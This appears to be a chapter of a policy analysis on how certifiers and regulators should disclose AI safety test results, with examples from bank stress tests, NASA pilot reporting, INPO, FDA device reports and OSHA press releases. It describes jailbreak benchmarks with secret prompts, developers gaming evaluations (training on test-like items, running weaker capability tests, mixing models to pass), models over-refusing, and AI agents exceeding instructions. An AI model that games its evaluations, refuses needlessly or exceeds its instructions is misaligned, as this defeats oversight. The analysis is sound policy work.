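Choosing at random which assessments to publish can help when few developers are of middling ability. In one of Xiao's schemes, every product that meets the standard gets a seal, and the certifier publishes detailed assessments of a random selection of them. Weak developers work to earn the same seal as stronger ones, while strong developers work to stand out in case the certifier publishes their details.

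According to a research summary by the American Economic Association, stricter certification on eBay widened the range of quality among sellers, much as the high bar does in the example. Consumers gained mostly in markets with more complaints, which may be the markets where they care most about quality. Xiang Hui, one of the researchers, suggested a lower bar for services like Uber, where people just need a ride and the aim is to weed out the worst drivers. Preventing AI catastrophes seems closer to that aim than to finding the best drivers.

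Pass marks also go out of date. If better tools raise a developer's k from 0.4 to 1, the developer would choose a safety level of 1 under full scores, but only 0.8 under a pass mark of 0.8. Because AI changes fast, a certifier would have to keep raising the pass mark or publish exact scores above it.

### Competition for rank

Some developers may care more about beating each other than about customers' exact opinion of them. Dubey and Geanakoplos (2010) found in *Grading exams* that letter grades often motivate students better than exact scores when the students care mainly about their rank in class.

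Suppose a strong developer scores between 70 and 90 if it works hard and between 60 and 80 if it doesn't. A weak developer scores between 40 and 60 if it works hard and between 30 and 50 if it doesn't. With exact scores, the strong developer always wins, so neither has any reason to work hard. Now suppose grades replace the scores, with an A for 75 or more, a B for 45 or more, and a C below that. Hard work raises the strong developer's chance of an A from 25% to 75%, and without an A it might only tie with the weak one. The weak developer also has a reason to work hard, because a B gives it a chance to tie.

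*Grading exams* also finds that a fixed scale motivates students better than grading on a curve, provided their scores are independent. That condition may not hold for AI models, because many developers use similar training methods and their models may share the same faults.

### When test results involve luck

In the certificate example, the developer controls its safety level exactly. Test results usually involve some luck, which can restore the case for publishing full scores. *Optimal Rating Design under Moral Hazard* (Saeedi and Shourideh, 2020) shows that if effort makes higher results more likely throughout the range, no rating gets more effort than publishing every result. With a single kind of effort, hiding some results helps only when effort changes how spread out the results are.

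If effort makes results more consistent, as maintenance does, the rating should reveal bad results and group the good ones together. Safety work may often be like this. Suppose a careful developer scores 20, 80 or 100 with probabilities of 10%, 80% and 10%. A careless one, which trains its model on questions like those in the test and hopes for the best, gets the same three scores with probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%. Customers expect care and pay according to the average score behind whatever they see:

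| What customers see | Average pay if careful | Average pay if careless | Reward for care |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact score | 76 | 68 | 8 |
| Whether the score is at least 80 | 76 | 64 | 12 |
| Whether the score is 100 | 76 | 81 | −5 |

Setting the pass mark so that only bad results fail increases the reward for care by half. A prize for perfect scores favors carelessness, because careless developers are more likely to win it.

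Research may work the other way, with effort making both failures and breakthroughs more likely. The best rating then hides how bad the low results are. In one of Saeedi and Shourideh's examples, effort increases the average result and the spread, and grouping the lowest 56% of results raises effort by about 22%. A certifier therefore needs to know how safety work affects the spread of test scores before deciding which scores to group. Developers and testing bodies could measure this by repeating the same tests after different amounts of safety work.

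### Who applies and who certifies

When certification is voluntary, a coarse grade can lead more developers to take part. *Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2018) finds that the public can learn more as a result, even though each grade reveals less.

The five developers in the unraveling example have safety scores of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. If certification costs each of them the equivalent of 45 points and the certifier publishes exact scores, only the developer with 90 applies. If the certifier instead gives the same certificate to every developer scoring at least 50, the public infers an average score of 70 for certified developers and 20 for the others, so all three qualifying developers apply. The average squared error in the public's estimates falls from 400 to 200.

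A certificate's popularity with developers doesn't show that its standard is high enough. In *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019) find that simple pass-fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers choose the test, and that raising the certification standard could make the market work better. An AI developer that chooses its own evaluations and announces that its model passed is in a similar position.

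Certifiers have interests of their own too. Albano and Lizzeri's *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (2001) studies a certifier in a market where buyers know very little about quality. The certifier improves quality, but not to the level that sellers would choose if buyers were fully informed. The certifier in the certificate example, by contrast, aims only to raise safety. Albano and Lizzeri's certifier can reach its preferred outcome with anything from full disclosure to noisy reports, because it can adjust its fees. According to *Opacity and honest certification* (2013), it chooses noisy reports if it can charge only a flat fee.

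A certifier must also be willing to fail a developer that misses the bar. Suppose that, with probability w, it passes a developer that has done no safety work, and customers still trust the certificate. A developer will now meet the bar only if doing so is worth more than the chance of passing without any safety work, so the highest workable bar falls from 2k to 2k(1 − w). For a developer with k = 0.4, the highest bar is 0.6 if the certifier passes a quarter of the developers that have done no safety work, and 0.4 if it passes half of them. Full scores also produce a safety level of 0.4.

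Xiao points out that a certifier concerned only with quality has no reason to cheat, because passing a bad product doesn't make it any better. A certifier that wants fees, wide adoption or public calm does have a reason. The pass-or-fail threshold also makes bribery more attractive. A developer with a safety level of 0.7 would gain only 0.1 if the certifier published its score as 0.8, but a false certificate would be worth the full 0.8.

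### Bank stress tests

Bank regulators have faced a similar choice with stress tests since the 2008 financial crisis. A stress test estimates whether a bank would have enough capital to survive a severe recession. The regulator sees the detailed results and decides how much to publish.

American regulators traditionally kept bank examinations confidential. *The Asset Market Effects of Bank Stress-test Disclosures* calls the Federal Reserve's publication of individual banks' stress-test results on May 7, 2009 a significant departure from that practice. Two years later, the Fed published less detail, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *Should Regulators Reveal Information About Banks?* (2014). At that time, only a bank's top managers saw the ratings it received in regular examinations. Chicago Booth's *Bank stress tests* explains that when Congress made stress tests compulsory, it required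 the Fed to disclose the results but let regulators decide how much detail to include.

The usual argument for publication is market discipline, as Goldstein and Sapra (2012) explain in *Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed?* Investors who know which banks are risky can put their money elsewhere. The main argument against it is the Hirshleifer effect, in which early news prevents people from sharing a risk. Goldstein and Leitner (2018), in *Stress tests and information disclosure*, find that publication can stop banks from sharing risks with one another, but that banks sometimes can't share risks unless something is published. Depending on the conditions, the best policy may be to publish everything, nothing, or only which banks are above a cutoff, or it may be more complicated.

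Suppose each bank must raise 1 by selling loans, and only the regulator knows what the loans are worth. There are three equally large groups of banks:

| | Value of loans | Nothing published | Everything published | Pass or fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal times | 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 | Every bank sells at 1.03 and survives | The weakest group fails | Unnecessary |
| Crisis | 0.4, 0.8 and 1.3 | Buyers offer 0.83, so every bank fails | The two weaker groups fail | The weakest group fails; the others sell at 1.05 |

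This matches an earlier version of the paper, in which Goldstein and Leitner found that regulators should disclose nothing in normal times and part of what they know in bad times.

The regulator in the example will be tempted to pass some of the weakest banks in a crisis. It can pass one in six of them before the price falls to 1, the least that banks need, much as the lenient test in the persuasion example could pass some unsafe systems. But once buyers are willing to pay at least 1 for a bank that passes, the regulator could save every bank by passing them all. Buyers who expect this will offer only 0.83, which is too little to save any bank. A pass can therefore save banks only if buyers trust the regulator to fail the rest of the weakest banks.

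Publishing more in bad times is also a difficult policy to follow, since investors may take a sudden increase in disclosure as a sign that times are bad. Smith School of Business' *Stress Tests* says regulators try to adjust their openness to the state of the economy, but that this is difficult in practice. It also mentions evidence that stress tests give market participants useful information during downturns, although many people argue that banks can game the tests. This evidence shows that investors learned something from publication, but not that banks then took fewer risks.

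The argument about risk sharing doesn't apply well to AI. Banks have reason to insure one another against losses, so hiding which bank is weak can help all of them. AI developers don't share the risk of an unsafe model like this, and a customer who unknowingly adopts one may be worse off. The problem of commitment is more relevant. A government that had promoted a model, or depended on it, might hesitate to fail it, especially if a failing result would alarm the public.

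### Keeping the test secret

The certificate example assumes that a developer can pass only by making its system safer. Suppose it can also inflate its test score without improving safety, and that inflation costs four times as much as the same amount of real improvement. The cheapest way to reach a score of 0.8 is then to combine 0.64 of real safety with 0.16 of inflation. If inflation costs the same as real improvement, the cheapest mix is 0.4 of each. The certificate is then no better than full scores, as long as customers can estimate and discount the inflation in a full score. If inflation costs less than real improvement, the certificate is worse than full scores.

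Hiding how a test works makes its results harder to inflate. The Fed has traditionally given banks only a broad description of the models behind its stress tests. Daniel Tarullo, then a Fed governor, argued in 2016 that "full disclosure would permit firms to game the system" by taking risks that the test measured badly. Banks complained that they could prepare carefully and still fail.

In *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, Leitner and Williams (2020) weigh these two concerns. In their analysis, a bank knows whether a risky asset is good for society, while the regulator's model gives only a rough estimate. The bank prefers the risky asset whether or not it is good for society, but is worse off if it invests and fails the test.

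Suppose the model passes 80% of good assets and 20% of bad ones. When the bank invests in an asset, it gains 1 if the asset passes and loses 1 if it fails. If the bank knows the result in advance, it invests in every asset that passes, including 20% of the bad ones. If it doesn't know the result, it avoids bad assets, because investing in one yields 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average. It still invests in good assets, which yield 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average.

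If failing costs the bank 5 instead of 1, even a good asset is worth 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2 under a secret test, so the bank avoids all risk. The regulator can solve this by making the test easier while keeping it secret. If the test passes 95% of good assets and 40% of bad ones, the bank invests in good assets and still avoids bad ones. Leitner and Williams prove that, within their model, a regulator that can choose the pass mark freely always does better with full secrecy than with full disclosure.

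The easier test would not work for a bank that loses only 0.5 by failing. A bad asset would be worth 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 to this bank, so it would invest. Leitner and Williams find that if banks differ enough and the regulator must use one pass mark for all of them, full disclosure is better than secrecy. They also find that it can be best to give banks a hint, such as whether the model's estimate is above some level, when banks have a large appetite for risk or when capital shortfalls are not very costly.

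In 2019, the Fed began disclosing more about certain equations and showing how its models treated hypothetical loan portfolios. In October 2025, it proposed publishing the models in full and inviting comment on important changes to them. Publication would address the banks' complaint about unexpected failures, and outsiders might find mistakes in the models. But it would also remove the protection against gaming that secrecy provides, though this would matter less if banks differ so much that a single secret test works badly anyway.

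### Safety benchmarks with secret prompts

AI benchmarks raise the same question, because a developer that knows the test prompts can train its model to answer them well. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that publishes grades but keeps its prompts secret. The benchmark comes from MLCommons, a consortium that develops tests for AI systems. It measures how well models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

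The researchers gave eight openly available models 264 hazardous prompts, first in plain form and then rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.1% to 18.7%. The public can see each model's overall grade and how much less safe it became under attack. Results for each type of hazard, such as weapons or violent crime, appear only as totals for all eight models.

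MLCommons withholds the attack prompts, the code and the settings of the automated judge. Publishing them could help attackers and let developers improve their scores without making their models more robust in general. MLCommons keeps the full records for confidential disclosure to authorized auditors and trusted researchers, who have the expertise to check the published grades. One member organization has reviewed the attacks.

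Reporting totals for all eight models also has a statistical purpose, because a single model's result would be very uncertain with only 24 original prompts for each hazard. If each prompt gave one independent result and the true rate of unsafe responses were 19%, the margin of error would be about 16 percentage points, twice the average increase under attack. The automated judge also makes mistakes. Maple and colleagues plan to publish results by hazard for individual models once they can report margins of error, but they expect to keep publishing only totals for indiscriminate weapons. Until then, developers share the blame for a bad figure, as they would with California's aggregate incident reports.

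Keeping the prompts secret doesn't fully prevent gaming. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe responses to jailbreaks than to plain requests. They may be robust, or they may have learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, even when the underlying request is harmless. A developer that doesn't know what a safety test contains might make its model refuse too much, just as a bank facing a secret stress test might avoid good assets.

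MLCommons divides the prompts for its general safety benchmark, more than 24,000 in each supported language, into a public practice set and a private test set. Developers can learn what kind of behavior the test measures without seeing the test questions. The Fed's hypothetical loan portfolios served a similar purpose, and Leitner and Williams warn that such examples could lead banks to hold more similar assets. Likewise, if all developers practice on the same prompts, their models may be left with the same weaknesses.

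The fear of gaming may justify less secrecy than people often claim. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue that those who run automated decision systems can use this fear as an excuse to hide mistakes or bias. Cofone and Strandburg don't count it as gaming when someone uses information about a test to become better qualified. By that standard, if a published prompt leads a developer to fix a general fault, publication has done some good. They recommend different disclosures for different audiences, and say that publishing error rates normally doesn't make a system easier to game. MLCommons publishes its judge's error rates and scoring rules, so outsiders can assess the grading without seeing the prompts.

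A secret test can still have a badly designed pass rule. Suppose a model must refuse at least 70% of dangerous requests in both biology and cybersecurity. One model refuses 95% in biology and 50% in cybersecurity, and another does the reverse, so both fail. But a developer that sends each request to one of the two models at random will refuse 72.5% in each area and pass, without improving either model.

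In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) study regulators that can see only a system's test results. They prove that a scheme of fees and licenses can attract every compliant developer and no others only if mixing systems that fail can never produce one that passes. A rule based on average refusals would meet this condition, but it would let a developer offset weakness in biology with strength in cybersecurity. A regulator could also reject any system that a mixture of failing systems could imitate, though this would exclude some compliant developers.

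### Capability thresholds

Under many developers' safety frameworks, a model that crosses a threshold for dangerous capabilities needs stronger safeguards, so here the developer benefits from a low score. If the public learns only which side of the threshold a model is on, it may get little warning of a dangerous capability. For example, if successive models score 5, 12, 19 and 26 against a threshold of 20, the public sees no change until the fourth. A regulator that received the scores could see the trend and prepare. Withholding the scores from rivals could also be useful where developers would cut corners if they knew a race was close.

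A capability threshold doesn't encourage safety work the way the certificate does. The easiest way to stay below it may be to run a weaker test, such as one that gives the model less time or fewer tools. A developer whose model scores 21 in a thorough test and 19 in a quick one can avoid the extra safeguards by choosing the quick one. A developer that also sets the threshold may be able to raise it when a model gets too close, as California's law allows. For a threshold to work, someone other than the developer has to control the test procedure and the threshold.

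The certificate example fits the safeguards better. A regulator could keep a set of attacks secret and require a model above the threshold to resist a certain share of them before release. Better safeguards would then be the main way to pass, and a developer whose model failed could not release it.

Luck and gaming would still affect the results, so the regulator might also check how much work went into the safeguards. In the best design that Camboni and Carnehl find for a pass-fail test combining both kinds of evidence, a candidate can pass with a high result alone, or with a lower result if it has also put in enough effort. For example, a developer might pass if its safeguards stopped 99% of attacks, or if they stopped 95% and inspectors confirmed that it had completed a required program of testing and repair. A developer whose safeguards stopped less than 95% would fail even if it had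 completed the program, because safeguards that weak may still be dangerous.

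## Confidential incident reports in aviation and nuclear power

A safety test finds only the faults its designers thought to look for. Other faults emerge when something nearly goes wrong in use, and often only the people who made the mistake know about it. If a regulator promises them confidentiality and a lighter penalty, they will report more, and others can learn from their reports. But people who expect leniency may also take less care.

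### A discount for confessing

In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) show how a regulator can avoid most of this trade-off. Suppose it catches 20% of violations and fines those violators 100 each, so the average fine per violation is 20. If it fines people who report themselves 19, reporting is slightly cheaper than staying quiet, so everyone who breaks the rule reports it. Breaking the rule still costs almost as much as before.

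Suppose that 1,000 people could gain something by breaking the rule, with gains spread evenly between 0 and 40. Each person breaks it if the gain is larger than the expected fine:

| Fine for people who report themselves | Violations | Violations the regulator learns about |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (no discount) | 500 | 100 |
| 19 | 525 | 525 |
| 10 | 750 | 750 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

With a fine of 19, the regulator learns about five times as many violations, but 5% more violations occur. A lower fine brings in more reports only because more people break the rule.

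Kaplow and Shavell point to two further advantages. The regulator saves money because it doesn't have to detect people who confess, and those people face a certain fine instead of an uncertain one. For example, someone with wealth of 144, whose utility is the square root of wealth, would accept a fine of up to 24.6 to avoid a 20% chance of losing 100.

The discount works less well when some companies are harder to catch than others. A company that thinks it has only a 5% chance of being caught expects to pay 5 if it stays silent, so it won't confess and pay 19. Lowering the fine for confessing to 4 would get that company to report, but would also weaken deterrence for everyone else.

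A reduced fine may not persuade violators to confess if their confessions are made public. Suppose a violator has a 20% chance of being caught and fined 100, and loses another 30 to bad press if the public hears of the violation. Staying silent then costs 0.2 × 130 = 26 on average, while a public confession costs at least 30, even with no fine. If reports are confidential, violators will confess for any fine below 26, and a fine just under 26 deters violations almost as much as before. So confidentiality need not weaken deterrence much, provided the regulator can replace the lost publicity with a fine.

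Mistakes are harder to deal with than deliberate violations, because some are nobody's fault and a fine can seem unjust. Suppose a precaution costs a pilot 1 and lowers the chance of a mistake from 10% to 4%. If a mistake leads to 20 in expected fines, the precaution saves 1.2 on average and is worth taking. If the fine for a self-reported mistake is 19, the precaution saves 1.14, which is still enough. With no fine, the pilot takes the precaution only if a mistake would do them other harm equivalent to at least 16.7. It usually would, because the pilot is on the plane and a mistake endangers them too.

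### Why pilots report to NASA

On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an air traffic clearance while approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington. They descended too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Investigators found that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and had narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the industry had no system for passing the warning to other airlines.

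The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting program in 1975 and soon handed the work of receiving reports to NASA, which also does aviation research. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA recognized that its enforcement role "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using the new program". NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since April 1976, with FAA funding.

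NASA receives each report with the sender's name on a detachable strip. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens next. Two analysts screen the report within five working days, and one of them may phone the sender with questions. NASA then returns the strip, stamped with the date, as proof that the sender filed a report, and keeps no copy of the strip. It also deletes other details that could identify anyone and eventually destroys the original report. After that, NASA can't name the sender, even if a court asks.

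NASA's promise of confidentiality does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA forwards reports of crimes, with names attached, to the Justice Department and the FAA. It also forwards reports of accidents, with names attached, to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents. The system is therefore mainly for near misses and minor violations. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) says that NASA has never breached confidentiality.

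Filing a report also protects the sender if the FAA learns of the violation in some other way. The FAA may still record a violation, but it won't impose a fine or suspend a license if all of these conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident, and did not show that the person was unqualified.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
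- The person sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they should have noticed it.

The FAA learns what went wrong but not who did it, and the sender pays no fine. In Kaplow and Shavell's scheme, by contrast, the enforcer learns who broke the rule and collects a small fine. Filing a report protects the sender if the FAA catches them some other way. The deadline matters because a pilot may have to file before finding out whether the FAA has noticed anything.

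The five-year condition preserves some of the penalty for people who keep making mistakes. Suppose again that the FAA catches 20% of violations and the penalty is 100. A pilot with a clean record who makes and reports one mistake in five years expects to lose nothing instead of 20. A pilot who makes and reports one mistake every year expects to lose about 33 over five years, compared with 100 without the waiver, because the waiver covers only the first violation that the FAA discovers.

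### From a report to a repair

The system received about 400 reports a month at first. It now generally receives more than 10,000 a month and has received over 2.3 million in total, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). In February 2026, it received 8,846 reports, slightly fewer than usual. Airline and air taxi pilots sent just over half of them, and mechanics sent only 260.

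When a report suggests a continuing hazard, NASA sends an alert without names to whoever can fix it. It sent 36 alerts that February, or one for every 246 reports. NASA can't order anyone to act, but recipients often do. After an alert in 2023, Los Angeles International Airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X that pilots could misread in bad weather. Another alert led the FAA to correct a chart that showed a holding pattern in the wrong direction.

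NASA also discusses alerts with the FAA in a monthly teleconference, publishes a newsletter of lessons from reports, and puts selected reports in a database that anyone can search. Most reports don't reach the database. InvestigateWest reported in an older article that only about 20% were fully processed, and that the system's funding had been flat since 1997 while reports reached record numbers.

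NASA credits the reporting system with contributing to several major changes, including a 1981 rule against distracting the crew during critical parts of a flight, and to early work on collision-avoidance equipment. But it calls the number of accidents the system has prevented "unknowable". Major airline accidents in the United States fell from 14 or 15 a year in the 1950s to four or five by 1991, even though the number of flights rose at least tenfold. But the reporting system existed for less than half of that period, and much else changed, including aircraft design.

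The number of reports doesn't measure safety either. Reports fell by 39% in 2020, presumably because the pandemic grounded so many flights. In 2025, a separate program run by the Air Charter Safety Foundation showed a downward trend in regulatory violations, but the foundation warned that employees might be taking part less. AIN's *ACSF ASAP reports dip altitude deviation still tops* (2025) cites NASA's continued high intake as a reason to think this explanation more likely.

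Confidentiality and the waiver have kept reports coming for 50 years, and some of those reports led to repairs. But nobody has shown how many of the reports would have arrived without the waiver, or whether it makes pilots less careful.

### Grades behind closed doors

The nuclear industry's scheme puts much more pressure on the companies it examines. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated told the industry to set and police its own standards, alongside stricter government rules. By the end of that year, the industry had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

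The most detailed account of how INPO works comes from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied it as a possible model for the oil industry after the 2010 spill. At the time, INPO inspected each of the 66 American nuclear sites every two years. A team of about 20 people, many on loan from other power companies, spent two weeks at the site and several more preparing and writing up the results. INPO paid salaries comparable to the industry's, which helped it avoid the lack of expertise common among government inspectors.

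INPO gives each site a grade from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year, its president gathers the chief executives of all the power companies in a private room and reads out every grade. An executive whose plant gets a 4 must explain why on the spot. About 40% of sites got a 1, and only 10% to 15% got a 3 or 4. A 5 triggers a shutdown, and no plant had received one since the late 1980s. At a larger dinner, INPO names only the plants with a 1, so the other guests don't learn how the rest were graded.

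The public never sees the grades. INPO shares lessons from its inspections with all its members without naming the plant. It meets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government regulator, four times a year to discuss trends, and notifies the NRC of serious problems at particular plants.

This is almost the reverse of the AI disclosure laws described earlier, under which rival developers learn only what the public learns. INPO tells the other companies everything about a plant's grade because they are expected to apply pressure, and they have good reason to. Suppose that a serious accident at any plant would cost each of 26 companies $1 billion, and that a repair would lower the chance of one by a percentage point. The repair is worth $10 million to the plant's owner but $260 million to the industry. Left alone, the owner would refuse to spend $50 million on it, but the other 25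 companies would want it done and might lend their own experts to help.

Insurance adds a financial penalty for weak plants without any public announcement. The industry's mutual insurer can look at plants' grades in INPO's office but gets no copies, and it charges well-rated plants lower premiums. A company that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight, and would risk losing its coverage.

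### What INPO achieved and what it missed

INPO showed its influence at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. From December 1984, its inspectors reported serious problems there, including operators asleep on the job. Dissatisfied with the owner's response, INPO sent more inspectors and a series of letters. These concerns prompted the NRC to order the plant shut in 1987. A panel convened by INPO then condemned the owner's plan for restarting it, and several top executives lost their jobs. In its first 15 years, INPO also persuaded other companies to shut plants or delay opening them, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*.

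Peach Bottom can support either side of the argument. INPO found the problems and criticized the plant privately for more than two years, but the problems were not fixed, and a regulator with legal powers had to close the plant. People living nearby didn't know about INPO's warnings during that time.

American nuclear plants became safer. Emergency shutdowns fell sharply, and the commission cites a sixfold improvement in a measure of radiation safety since the 1980s and concludes that INPO appears to have helped. INPO's effect is hard to isolate because every company that runs a nuclear plant belongs to it, which leaves no comparison group, and because the NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has accused INPO of inspecting some plants too leniently and questioned whether an industry-funded organization can be impartial.

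The best-known failure came in 2002 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. During repairs that March, workers discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a football-sized hole through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin stainless steel lining was holding back the reactor's high-pressure water. The corrosion had been growing for years. On a two-year cycle, INPO would have inspected the plant at least once during that time, but neither it nor the NRC stopped the damage.

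The NRC had wanted the plant inspected by the end of 2001, but the owner, FirstEnergy, persuaded the agency to wait until February. In 2006, the company agreed to pay $28 million to resolve a criminal case over false statements its employees had made to the NRC about earlier inspections.

Davis-Besse shows that peer pressure can fail when peers don't know about the problem. Publishing INPO's grades might not have helped, because the NRC's public ratings of the plant gave no warning either. But secrecy makes it hard to learn from the failure. Outsiders can't compare INPO's past grades with later accidents and near misses, so they can't tell whether a grade of 1 means that a plant is safe or that it impresses inspectors.

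### The hidden device reports

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) kept some reports about medical devices confidential for a different reason, which was to reduce the number its staff had to read. Manufacturers must report injuries and malfunctions to the FDA, and most of these reports go into a public database called MAUDE. By the late 1990s, about 15 staff were reading thousands of reports a month, many of them nearly identical. In 1997, the FDA began to let some manufacturers send regular summaries of well-known problems instead. The summaries did not appear in MAUDE.

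KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices* revealed the size of the program in March 2019. In 2016, for example, the public database, MAUDE, received 84 reports of injuries and malfunctions involving surgical staplers, while the FDA received nearly 10,000 in summaries. People who relied on MAUDE saw fewer than 1% of the known stapler incidents.

Douglas Kwazneski, a surgeon, searched MAUDE after a stapler locked up during an operation and found nothing. When he surveyed leading surgeons, more than two-thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had. Even Robert Califf, who became an FDA deputy commissioner in 2015 and led the agency from February 2016 to January 2017, said he had never heard of the summary program.

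A partly public record can be worse than none if readers think it is complete. A surgeon who saw 84 public reports of stapler problems had reason to think that staplers rarely failed, but would have asked colleagues or the manufacturer if they had known that the FDA withheld other reports. The exemptions from public reporting also distorted competition, because a manufacturer that had one looked safer than a rival that reported everything publicly. One consultant told KFF Health News that sales representatives could print out just the public reports.

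Shuren, who ran the FDA's device center, announced the end of the program in June 2019 in *Statement on agency's efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting*. He defended its purpose, saying the summaries had let reviewers concentrate on new dangers, since product labels often already described the known ones. This was a reasonable aim, but it required the FDA to act on what it received. An FDA official had noted in a 2004 article that stapler makers had filed more than 5,100 reports in the program's first 28 months. The FDA began reviewing stapler safety only after the 2019 investigation, and put the devices in a stricter category in 2021.

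The FDA also had trouble enforcing the program's limits. According to KFF Health News' *Five Things We Found In The FDA's Hidden Device Database*, the data the FDA released covered 5.7 million incidents, including 176 deaths. The program excluded all deaths except some linked to older heart valves, so 59 of the deaths should not have been there. Manufacturers appeared to have corrected only eight of those 59 in later summaries. The FDA replied that the 59 deaths were 0.001% of all reports.

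The raw totals can also mislead because they don't adjust for how often people use each device. Blood glucose meters accounted for 2.4 million incidents, but millions of people with diabetes use them several times a day. The released reports don't show how many injuries earlier publication would have prevented.

NASA removes the names from incident reports and publishes what happened, so pilots can learn from each other's mistakes. The FDA withheld the descriptions of what happened, which surgeons needed in order to choose a device or prepare for its failure. Secrecy also did little to make manufacturers more candid, because they already had a legal duty to report. The FDA's replacement program accepts summaries of malfunctions but publishes them in the public database. Patient advocates still complain that one entry can cover more than a hundred incidents.

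### Would this work for AI developers?

Confidential reporting prevents disasters only if small incidents come first. Suppose that each time a hazard appears, it causes a disaster with probability a, and otherwise somebody reports it with probability r. The chance that a report arrives before the first disaster is

(1 − a)r / (a + (1 − a)r)

If one incident in 100 is a disaster, reporting only 10% of the others gives a 91% chance of a warning before the first disaster. If half of all incidents are disasters, the chance is only 50%, even when people report every near miss. Incidents in which AI agents exceed their instructions are probably like the first case, since developers see them often and they usually do little harm. Incidents in which a model helps someone make a biological weapon may be closer to the second. California's confidential channel is badly suited to the first kind because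 its threshold excludes most minor incidents.

Incident reports are also harder to anonymize in AI than in aviation. American aviation has so many pilots and airports that removing a few details makes a report anonymous. There are only a handful of AI developers, so removing an engineer's name may protect the engineer but still reveal the company. Some lessons would also be dangerous to publish in full, and a rival could infer a developer's progress from them. Whoever receives the report could describe the failed safeguard and leave out the capability, but would need considerable expertise to separate the two.

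That recipient would also have to be trusted. NASA had technical knowledge, no power to punish pilots and no airline to promote. By contrast, the American Petroleum Institute wrote safety standards for drilling while lobbying for the oil industry, and people in the industry told the oil spill commission that those standards had sunk to the "lowest common denominator". An AI industry group that lobbied against regulation would have the same conflict of interest, and a prosecutor's office would have the problem the FAA foresaw in 1975. A government testing institute without enforcement powers would be closer to NASA.

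INPO's method depends on an accident at one company hurting the others, which may not happen among AI developers. Suppose an accident costs one developer $1 billion in sales, and its customers move to four rivals, each of which gains $250 million. Those rivals have no financial reason to help prevent the accident. But if the government responded with industry-wide restrictions that cost each rival more than $250 million, they would all want to prevent it. INPO's founders faced this kind of shared threat after Three Mile Island. The oil spill commission thought that companies' fear of revealing technical secrets to competitors could make a similar organization harder to create in the oil industry, and AI developers have at least as many secrets to protect.

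All these schemes also need a regulator that can still punish companies. In 2004, the US Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary program. It ended the program in 2008, after banks such as Bear Stearns badly underestimated the danger of falling house prices. Its chairman called the program "fundamentally flawed". INPO, by contrast, could turn to the NRC when Peach Bottom's owner resisted.

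Reduced penalties for self-reporting may work less well for AI because incidents are harder to detect. The FAA can learn of a pilot's mistake from air traffic controllers, but many AI incidents happen on a developer's own computers. If a developer sees a 2% chance of getting caught and the fine is $1 million, California's maximum, its expected fine for staying silent is $20,000. It won't confess if confessing brings a larger fine than that. A fine that low would bring in reports but give the developer little reason to be careful. Employees who could safely report violations, or evaluators working inside the company, might raise the chance of detection to 20%. The regulator could then set the fine for confessing at almost $200,000, though that is still small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

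## Public grades and named violators

When a regulator publishes a company's safety record, customers, workers, investors and voters can punish the company for a bad one. Studies of American workplaces, water suppliers and mines provide good evidence that publication can make operators more careful. The evidence from restaurants and heart surgery is less encouraging, because public scores tempted people to improve the scores by means other than taking more care.

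### Naming the worst workplaces

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspects American workplaces. In May 2009, it told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to fines above a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. Only about 1% of inspections led to fines that large. OSHA sent the releases to local newspapers and trade publications but did not announce the cutoff.

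The cutoff created something close to an experiment, because a workplace with a $41,000 fine is much like one with a $39,000 fine. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2017) examines later violations at each workplace's neighbors, meaning other workplaces in the same sector within 5 kilometers. The regional offices applied the rule loosely, so crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 26 percentage points. Inspectors later found 0.45 fewer violations per inspection at the neighbors of workplaces just above the cutoff than at the neighbors of those just below it, where the average was 2.36. If press releases caused the whole difference, each one reduced violations at neighbors by about 1.7 per inspection (0.45/0.26), or 73% of that average.

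Several checks support this result. Johnson found no effect at made-up cutoffs, or at $40,000 in regions that had not yet adopted the rule. Workplaces in other sectors did not improve, even nearby ones. According to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, smaller effects reached workplaces in the same sector up to 50 kilometers away.

Johnson's 2017 draft estimated that OSHA would need at least 40 extra inspections to match the effect of one press release. The figure in the published article is 210, according to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020).

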